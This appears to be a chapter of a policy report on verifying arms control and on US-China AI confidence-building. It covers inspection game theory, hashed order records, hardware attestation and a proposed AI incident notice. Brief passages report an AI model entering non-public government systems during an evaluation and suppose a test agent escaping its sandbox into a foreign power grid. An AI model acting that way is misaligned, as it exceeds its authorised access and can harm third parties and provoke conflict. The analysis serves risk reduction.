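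The Vienna Document deals mainly with ground forces. Under it, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) give notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invite observers at 13,000 troops, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. The OSCE notes that an earlier rule, from 1975, required notice only at 25,000 troops. Each state accepts up to three inspections a year, and up to 15 visits to check the data it supplies about its forces. A state worried about unusual activity can ask for an explanation and then call a meeting.

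Several states used this procedure in April and December 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine. Russia refused to answer one inquiry but accepted a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2022, before the full-scale invasion, Russia stopped hosting inspections and visits, citing the pandemic. Requests for an explanation could not have prevented a war that Russia had chosen, but its neighbours could learn something from its refusal.

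Compliance with the document has since declined as the parties complained about each other. In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it had stopped supplying data about its forces. It had accused 29 countries of giving late notice of exercises, and said its next steps would depend on what others did, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In June 2025 the Russian delegation to the OSCE (2025) acknowledged three requests to explain why it had sent no data for 2024. It also complained that Czechia and Ukraine had not sent it their calendars of military activities.

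The German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for blocking an update of the document since 2016. According to the Arms Control Association, however, Russia and NATO members have each wanted to modernise it, but never at the same time. In December 2026, Russia's chief arms control delegate in Vienna questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in a future arrangement, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

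### Cheating and misunderstanding

These agreements could reduce danger in two ways that are easy to confuse. Counting warheads helps to catch a government that is secretly exceeding a limit, while advance notice of an exercise or a missile test helps a rival avoid mistaking it for an attack. American officers could not use an exact count of Russia's warheads to determine whether a missile on their screens was a test, and Russia could hide a hundred missiles even if it announced every test on time.

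In 2023 the United States made its arsenal harder for Russia to verify but kept giving notice of missile launches so that Russia would recognise a test. That June it stopped sending most New START notifications in response to Russia's suspension of the treaty. The State Department (2023) explained that most of these notifications existed to help each side check the other's compliance. According to the department, the United States continued to notify Russia of its long-range missile launches and major strategic exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989.

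Notices therefore do more than warhead counts to prevent accidental escalation, but a rule keeping armed uncrewed boats out of a strait would need both inspections and notices. Patrols would have to catch armed boats that entered, and owners would have to announce unarmed ones so that nobody fired on them by mistake.

### How much detection is enough

The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier assumed that each side notices every breach. Real inspectors miss some, and a little algebra shows how many they can miss before cheating pays. The payoffs are the same as before:

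- *T* = 5 for a side that cheats while the other complies
- *R* = 3 for each side when both comply
- *P* = 1 for each side when both cheat

Let *d* be the chance of catching a breach in the period when it happens, and δ (delta) the weight a side gives to the next period. If δ is 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 points now. δ falls if leaders care less about the future or doubt that the relationship will last. A side that catches a breach retaliates by cheating in every later period.

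A side that always complies gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats once gets *T* now. It then gets *P* for ever if the other side catches it and *R* for ever if not, so its expected total is

*T* + δ[*dP* + (1 − *d*)*R*]/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

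δ*d*(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*)

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose later, and the right side is what it gains at once. Dividing by δ(*R* − *P*) gives the detection rate that sustains restraint:

*d* ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*) / [δ(*R* − *P*)]

With these payoffs, inspectors must catch at least 11% of breaches if δ is 0.9, and 67% if it is 0.6. At 0.5 they must catch every breach, and below that even perfect inspection is not enough. The threshold is the same for a side that plans to cheat in every period until inspectors catch it.

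Inspectors do not need to see everything, as long as both sides expect to go on dealing with each other. But governments probably give the future less weight in a crisis. A government that expects a war within months has little reason to care about losing an agreement next year, so an inspection system that was good enough in quiet times may suddenly fail.

A hypothetical example shows how a warhead count could meet the standard. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 20 of them. Ten inspections a year, each checking one missile at random, would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 20. That is well above 11%, though below 67%. If the country had loaded only four missiles, the chance would be about 10%, just too low. But a smaller violation also brings a smaller gain, which lowers the threshold. This helps explain why the State Department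 could suspect Russia of slightly exceeding the warhead limit without concluding that its noncompliance threatened American security.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that both sides know the payoffs and the detection rate, that they detect a breach in the same period or never, that a victim cannot infer a breach from its own losses, and that retaliation is immediate and permanent. In the INF case, retaliation was neither certain nor quick. With the payoffs above and δ at 0.9 a year, even a violation that the other side was certain to notice would benefit the violator if it went unanswered for seven years.

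### False alarms and consultation

The formula also assumes that there are no false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance of one each year, perhaps because analysts misread a satellite picture. If every alarm triggers permanent retaliation, an agreement between two honest governments will last 20 years on average.

False alarms also make cheating more attractive. A government may be punished even if it complies, and it has less to gain from an agreement that may collapse even if nobody cheats. With these payoffs and δ at 0.9, a 5% false-alarm rate means that, to deter cheating, inspectors must detect 21% of real breaches instead of 11%.

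Consultation before retaliation can make the agreement viable again, even if some cheats escape, provided it exposes enough false alarms. Suppose that talks clear up nine out of ten false alarms but also wrongly clear one in five detected violations. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.5% and the detection rate to 16%. The threshold is then about 12%, so complying is again the better choice, and the agreement between honest governments lasts 200 years on average.

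The inspection treaties provided for such talks. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, which met 26 times in 13 years and settled many details of how inspections should work. New START required a similar commission to meet at least twice a year. After suspending the treaty, Russia rejected an American proposal for an emergency session in March 2023. The United States therefore lost both the inspections and the forum for raising its suspicions at about the same time.

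### Why software is harder to inspect

Autonomy is harder to verify than a missile, which is large, slow to build and easy to recognise. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argue that inspectors could easily verify a ban on all armed vehicles without crews, since most would have no room for a crew. Verification is harder if a treaty allows remotely controlled weapons but bans autonomous ones. Some weapons can already find, track and rank targets, then wait for a person to give the order. Making such a weapon fully autonomous might take no more than flipping a software switch, and a rival usually cannot observe whether a person is in control.

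Reading the code would not settle whether a system complies with a treaty. Even clear, well-documented software is hard to interpret, and a government could disguise or encrypt the relevant part, as Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* Many modern systems also contain neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of learned values instead of written instructions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, methods for interpreting these networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if an inspection succeeded, the next software update might make its findings out of date.

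Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than any of this. Counting covered warheads teaches an inspector very little about how to build one, but an inspector who reads a boat's software could copy it or work out how to fool it. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) therefore thinks governments are unlikely to disclose the weaknesses of their military AI, especially to adversaries.

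He suggests looking at the hardware and the intentions behind it. If a country sends a drone with autonomous navigation to its border, the neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there. States could adapt the Vienna Document's exchanges on budgets, doctrine and new equipment to answer that question. This is more realistic than inspecting code, but it would not show whether a person had ordered a particular shot. The Vienna Document also leaves out warships, so it offers little guidance for boats.

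Outsiders may still detect a large programme. Gubrud and Altmann expected a powerful autonomous weapon to need extensive testing that a government would struggle to hide. That argument is probably weaker now than in 2013, because developers can do much more of the testing in simulation.

### Sealed records of who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann proposed to verify human control instead of the absence of autonomy. They wanted each use of a remotely operated weapon to leave a record that its owner could keep secret but could not later rewrite. The scheme depends on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. The scheme works like this:

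1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, who might each need a physical key to use the weapon.
2. When the operator selects a target and orders an attack, the system saves the stretch of data leading up to the order. The operator's government keeps this record.
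3. A "glass box" attached to the console, so called because its design is public, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order.
4. The console's box sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from an international body visit periodically. They check the boxes and copy the hashes and times, but they do not see the records.
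6. If someone later accuses the government of using an autonomous weapon, the body asks for the record of that attack. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It also checks that the order came before the shot.

If the hashes match, the government has not altered the record since the attack. The hash on the weapon's box also shows that the weapon was in contact with that console. A shot without a matching order would be strong evidence that the weapon had fired by itself.

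The weakest point is the recording. A hash proves that nobody has changed a file since it was hashed, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. In 2013 a government would have struggled to fake the video as the attack happened, but AI can now generate convincing video. A program could also send the commands while an officer sat at the console, or the officer could approve every target without looking. A government could keep some weapons off the register.

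If a thief stole the international body's database, the times recorded beside the hashes would show how often a military was using its weapons and when. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. The scheme also requires governments to register every remotely operated weapon, which would reveal how many they have.

In his 2014 article Gubrud added the possibility of checking a quota of records at random. This would matter a great deal for deterrence, because if the inspecting body could request records only on suspicion, a government could avoid detection by using autonomous weapons where nobody was likely to notice.

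### Collision logs and software seals

The proposal covers attacks, but many peacetime incidents are collisions. A similar log could record a boat's steering commands, sensor readings and link failures. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an entry would break the chain from that point on. The boat would regularly send its latest hash to a neutral body. After a collision, its owner could release only the entries from the few minutes around it, and the neutral body could confirm that they were unedited.

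In the hypothetical encounter between two boats on crossing courses, the log could show that the American boat had lost its link and that nobody had ordered it to hold its course, but not who had jammed the link. The owner could rewrite entries made since the last hash went out, so the boat would have to send hashes often, and each transmission might give away its position. Checking the evidence might take days, so the two sides would still need a hotline in the first hour. The log could later support or contradict what the caller had said.

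Hardware attestation addresses the risk that software changes overnight. When a machine starts, a protected chip calculates a hash of the software and signs the hash with a built-in secret key. A remote computer can then check that the machine is running a particular version. Phones and cloud servers already use this method.

A rival could not learn from the hash what the software does. But if it had watched a boat give way for a year, attestation could show that the boat was still running the same version, which would make those observations more useful. The boat might still behave differently in a war, because the same program can contain separate instructions for peace and war. Attestation is also harder in military use than in commercial use, because the party with a motive to cheat is the boat's owner, who has years alone with the chip to extract its key. The owner could also leave the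 approved computer running and steer the boat with another.

| Method | What it could show | What it could not show | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | An order preceded the shot, and the record is unaltered | That a person really made the decision | Number of weapons, timing of attacks |
| Chained collision logs | What the boat recorded before a collision | Who jammed it, or whether its sensors were right | Position when it transmits, and the released minutes |
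| Hardware attestation | The software has not changed | What the software will do in a new situation | Dates of updates |

### Demonstrating restraint

A government can also try to make its restraint believable without opening its systems to inspection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use far superior AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who did not believe this might attack before the United States acquired such AI.

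One approach is to make a promise that would be damaging to break. For example, a president could publicly commit to respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the commitment would hurt the country's reputation. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. Damage that looks serious today may look trivial to a government that has become overwhelmingly powerful. And the people in charge may change, or change their minds, so even a sincere promise may later mean little.

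Under the detection formula, the shift in power could make cheating worthwhile even if detection were certain. This would happen if *T*, the gain from cheating once, rose from 5 to more than 21 while δ stayed at 0.9, because the gain would then exceed any loss from retaliation.

Patell and Guest call the other approach a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared conduct difficult or impossible. They consider several of the more technical options, such as escrow mechanisms, speculative and say they may need future technology. They are more hopeful about realistic cases in which rivals are unsure what the United States could or would do. A little more confidence might then be enough for rivals to decide against an attack.

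The stakes are far lower for a patrol boat, so a modest guarantee could be more useful. A navy could build its surveillance boats without weapon mounts and let a rival's officers check the hulls for explosives. Such an inspection would be closer to counting warheads than to reading code, and it would be useful even if the software remained secret. But the officers would have to keep coming back, because the navy could load explosives after they left.

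### China's objection

Rules about behaviour that a rival can observe for itself avoid some of Chinese experts' objections to verification. These experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side and should come after trust. There is a good argument that it does favour the stronger side. A country with a small arsenal may rely on hiding it, so inspections that reveal where the weapons are would also show a rival where to strike. Inspection also reveals more about a closed society than an open one, because outsiders already know more about the open one. The Soviet Union, too, long objected to inspections on its soil.

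The burden of inspections can also make cheating harder to deter. Suppose inspections reduce the weaker side's payoff by 1 point a year for as long as the agreement lasts, whether that side complies or cheats. With δ at 0.9, its detection threshold doubles from 11% to 22%, because it now loses less if the agreement collapses. A more intrusive system therefore has to catch more cheating to offset the burden it adds.

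China's demand that trust come first is less convincing. Inspection is most useful between governments that do not trust each other, and the INF inspections began while the Soviet Union still existed and the two sides had thousands of missiles aimed at each other. Rivals that wait for trust may get verification only when they hardly need it. The demand may also suit China, which is expanding its forces and may not want them counted.

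Software inspections may reverse the imbalance that worries Chinese experts. If the United States had the better system, Chinese inspectors could learn more from its code than American inspectors could learn from China's. The United States would then have at least as much reason as China to refuse inspections.

China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would similarly leave the checking to an international body, and each government would keep its own records unless the body asked for them. That might be easier for China to accept than visits by American officers. But China would still have to register all its remotely operated weapons, and a weaker military might want to hide how many it has.

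## The US–China pledge of human control and the AI incident channel

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Between the two meetings, their governments promised to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither side can verify the pledges, and the channel has no published rules. Experience with older hotlines suggests that the channel could still be valuable, because a prompt explanation can keep an accident from looking like an attack, but only if the other side answers and believes the explanation.

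### From Lima to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. The pledge covers only the decision to use the weapons, so each side remains free to use AI in the warning systems and intelligence reports that a president would rely on to make that decision.

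In September 2026, the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade consultations. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

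On 24 September Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it, Sputnik reported. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own list of results on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

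| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

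The rest of the wording is almost identical, so the negotiators probably agreed on one text and each government then added its preferred name for the technology. "Next exchange" most likely means the second, after the New York talks. The difference between "by" and "in" is small but could have confused people, since Sputnik's Chinese service translated the American version as "before November".

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and Chinese officials still write "AI". The difference is harmless if the two terms mean the same thing, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which would exclude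 a patrol boat's autopilot. Bessent has also spoken of incidents involving each side's "SI models", which suggests the large systems that AI companies build. If faulty navigation software steered an American boat into a Chinese one, Beijing might therefore expect notice of an "AI incident" that Washington did not consider an "SI incident" it had to report.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

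### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in several ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
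- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

A rule requiring a human to take part in every military decision would forbid an uncrewed boat to choose its own course when its radio link fails. The boat could steer itself, and perhaps even return fire, if the rule covered only major operations. Most of the encounters that could start an accidental conflict are minor, such as a close pass or a collision, so a rule about major operations would apply only after an encounter had already escalated seriously.

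"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024. An officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software is involved, but he controls the attack only if he has the time and information to reject it. The difference matters because human involvement has both prevented and caused disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was descending towards them.

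Beijing has not confirmed Bessent's account. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" among areas for cooperation, after farm products and energy. The report contains nothing about military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Xi's sentence is broad enough to include armed forces, but he was saying what the two countries ought to do, and he had said much the same in September. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

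China may simply have left the point out of a short summary, or it may have agreed to less than Bessent described. Bessent called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound firm. Without a joint text, an American officer who accused China of breaking the pledge could not cite any wording that China had accepted.

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later the governments still had not announced a date (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Neither seems to have announced since then that it happened. Officials may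 have met quietly, or the governments may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

Beijing has therefore confirmed human control over nuclear use, the general principle that AI should stay under human control, and the plans for a dialogue and a channel. Bessent is the only source for the limit on major military action.

### Lessons from earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline to remove that delay. Berkowitz notes that some have compared the new AI channel to this hotline, which is known as the "red telephone" but was originally a pair of teleprinters. The designers chose writing because leaders who speak through interpreters in a crisis can easily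 misunderstand each other. Operators at each end sent test messages around the clock, often passages from literature, so they would know at once if the line failed.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, the US Navy launched carrier aircraft to help it. Soviet ships were watching the carriers, and their officers could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Johnson could predict this misunderstanding because he knew what the Soviet crews would see, so he used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate.

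Two sides that set up a communication line must still agree on what to use it for. The September 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents settled this for the most dangerous cases. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. The owner of a weapon involved in an accident had to try to make it harmless. An officer who discovered such a problem therefore did not have to debate first whether to tell the other side.

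In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow the next year. Their staff work day and night and exchange messages in fixed formats. Most of the messages are routine, such as notices of missile tests. The thousands of notifications under New START passed through these centers. Routine traffic keeps the equipment working and the staff in practice. It also makes an unusual message easier to recognise, because staff at both ends know what a normal one looks like.

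The centres are also the closest precedent for an AI channel. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them to notify each other of cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this arrangement to warn Moscow about interference in the American presidential election. The message got through, but Russia denied any interference, and the channel offered no way to resolve an accusation of a deliberate act.

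China's response to the balloon incident of February 2023 shows a more basic problem, which is that a government may decline to use a working channel. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said that it immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers and that China declined. The two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China insisted that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course. If so, its minister turned down a chance to explain an accident, perhaps because he thought that taking the call would make the shootdown look acceptable.

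Russian officers kept answering the deconfliction line in Syria even after their government announced that it was suspended, because their own pilots were in danger. An AI channel needs to give whoever receives a message a similar reason to respond. Bessent's description of the channel, as reported by EconoTimes, is mostly about enabling the sender to give a swift warning. The governments have not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

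### An example of an AI incident notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes, the company said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the same accident in a rival's network would be much harder to explain.

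Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent escapes its test environment and enters the control network of a power company in Guangdong. Chinese defenders see an intrusion from American IP addresses. If this happens during a stand-off near Taiwan, they may suspect that the United States is preparing to cut the power before an attack.

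The trigger for a notice could have two parts, adapted from the 1971 agreement. A government would have to report an event if its country's AI system had acted without authority in a way that affected the other country, and if the other side could mistake this for a deliberate act. It would report before it knew the cause, because finding the cause might take weeks. The first notice could be as short as this:

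> This is notice 1, sent at 18:40 UTC. At 17:55 we learned that software under test in the United States had entered a Guangdong power company's network without authorization. It can read and change files on the machines listed below. We do not know whether it has changed any files. We have cut its connection to the United States. You may block or delete it, and we will not treat that as a hostile act. We will send our next message by 20:40.

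The list of machines is the most useful part, because it lets Chinese engineers find the intruding American software and gives them a reason to answer. The permission to delete the software also matters, because they might otherwise worry that removing it would provoke a response.

The sender could withhold the model's design, its training data, the company's name and the names of other victims outside China. It would be harder to withhold the flaw that let the agent in, because the Chinese engineers need to know about it to fix it. But American intelligence agencies might want to keep using that flaw. The two governments could agree beforehand that a notice must contain enough information to stop the damage, even if it does not explain how the model found the flaw. They should also settle whether the receiving side may keep a copy of the software. Otherwise, they could repeat their 2016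 argument over the underwater glider.

The reply could follow a timetable:

1. Within 10 minutes, a duty officer in China confirms that the message has arrived and that he understands it. He needs no political approval for this, because he accepts nothing in it.
2. Within two hours, a technical specialist reports whether the engineers have found the software and asks for anything they need.
3. Within 24 hours, the American side sends what it has learned about the cause, and corrects any mistakes in the first notice.
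4. At the next meeting of the AI dialogue, both sides review how the exchange went.

The 10-minute step is the most important one for China, where a junior officer may be reluctant to answer a foreign government without instructions. A non-binding confirmation would at least let Washington know that someone had received its message.

The channel would also depend on the company telling its own government, and a company that fears lawsuits or embarrassment may wait. A government that knows about an incident may also hesitate to report it. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 11 March, a day after Pakistan had announced it. Pakistan did not retaliate, but its officers had to assess the missile without an explanation.

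### Why a rival might not believe it

A government could attack the power network deliberately and then send the same notice as cover. An example with invented numbers shows when the notice would still be informative. Suppose Chinese analysts see a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They expect the United States to report 90% of real accidents and to send a false notice after 20% of deliberate attacks.

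- If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate falls to about 9% (0.3 × 0.2 / [0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9]).
- If no notice arrives, the chance rises to about 77% (0.3 × 0.8 / [0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1]).

If the analysts expected false notices after 60% of attacks, a notice would lower their estimate only to 22%. The sender can make the notice more convincing by giving away something an attacker would want to keep, such as a list that includes machines the defenders had not yet found. An attacker who sent that list would lose access to those machines. A notice is also more convincing if it arrives before the defenders have detected anything than if it follows their complaint.

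The second calculation shows a danger of a reliable channel. Once a rival expects a notice after every accident, silence suggests that an incident was an attack. A company that hides an accident for a day could therefore make its government look like an attacker, even though officials knew nothing about it.

A government could also misuse the channel by sending a vague notice to see how much the other side has detected, or by publishing a confidential reply to embarrass it. The risk of embarrassment is a good reason to keep exchanges private, as navies did under INCSEA. A third party could forge a message during a crisis, which is now much easier because AI can write convincing text and imitate voices. The 1963 hotline relied on encryption keys that each side delivered through its embassy, and an AI channel would need an equivalent way to verify the sender.

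Distrust between the governments is also high. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks. If China reported that one of its models had accidentally entered an American network, American officials would probably suspect an attack first. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack unless both agree on when to give notice and how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

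The channel also lacks a clear link to the armed forces. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the American side, while the two militaries are negotiating their own memorandum on crisis communication. If a software failure caused an uncrewed boat to ram a Chinese ship, officials would need to know which channel to use, because sending conflicting explanations would be worse than sending one late.

### The wider talks on military AI

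The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, train its users, define each system's purpose, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the revised version left that out, a year before Biden and Xi agreed on it in Lima.

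The declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors. It addresses accidents more directly than the presidents' pledges do, since testing and an off switch could prevent some accidents. But the states that have joined it are mostly American allies and partners, so it does little to make encounters between rivals safer.

Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. At their conference in November 2026 they extended the group's work but did not authorize it to negotiate a binding treaty.

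The main positions are far apart:

- The United States argues that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and prefers voluntary commitments to a new treaty.
- Russia also considers existing law sufficient and opposes new binding rules. It voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4.
- China has said that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. In a 2018 paper, its definition included weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. China abstained on the 2023 resolution.
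- More than 120 states, among them Austria and Mexico, want a treaty. Most of them would ban weapons that work without meaningful human control and regulate the rest.

China's definition helps explain how Xi can endorse human control while his armed forces develop autonomous weapons. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets would fall outside the proposed ban if an operator could still call it back.

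### Can an unverifiable pledge change anything?

The sceptical case is that neither side can catch the other breaking the pledge, because a rival cannot see whether a person or a program gave an order. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise that nobody can check does little to stop either side from defecting. Lonergan points out that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and do not change the balance of AI power. The 2024 pledge may also have required no change from either side, since the United States already intended to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and China probably did too.

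But a decision to use nuclear weapons may not be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that hands this decision to software risks a catastrophe from its own faulty program, and gains little if its rival keeps people in charge. Its main reason to delegate is the fear that the rival has already done so and could strike before its own leaders had time to act. The payoffs might look like this, with A's first:

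| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A believes there is a chance *p* that B keeps people in charge. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it does the same and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it delegates, so keeping people in charge is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. An unverifiable pledge therefore changes A's best choice if it raises A's confidence from 60% to 70%. B has no reason to lie, because it does best when both sides keep people in charge.

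The fear behind the talks has a historical basis. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders, but its designers kept officers in the launch chain.

The same reasoning does not apply to weapons whose speed wins battles. If A gains 5 instead of 3 by delegating while B keeps people in charge, A does better by delegating whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Missile defence and combat between drone swarms probably fit this case. The nuclear pledge is therefore more likely to hold than the Shenzhen understanding, which would restrain both governments in the kind of war where they most want fast machines.

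Supporters also argue that the pledges create habits. Lonergan thinks the September arrangements make more sense as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they could reduce secrecy and make talking easier. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News. The idea of human control has survived a change of American president, and if Bessent is right, it has spread from nuclear weapons to other major operations. Officials in either country who oppose letting software make decisions can now cite their own president.

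The history of INCSEA only partly supports this argument. Its annual reviews created habits, but the two navies had specific rules to discuss and incidents to complain about. The AI dialogue has neither yet, and its first promised exchange may have been delayed. A vague pledge can also do harm if governments believe it has dealt with the problem, or use it as an excuse to resist a treaty.

The channel could become routine sooner than the pledges, because officials can practise using it without agreeing on what human control means. The two governments could begin with a daily test message, as the operators of the 1963 hotline did. If one side stopped answering, the other would find out from a routine test instead of during a crisis.

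## Trading algorithms and market circuit breakers

Competing trading programs can do serious damage in seconds, before anyone could answer a hotline. Stock and futures exchanges therefore halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. Rival trading firms accept these halts mainly because they trade through an exchange that can stop them all at once. Two navies have no equivalent intermediary, so only some of the markets' methods would work at sea.

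### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the flash crash together. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the executive summary.

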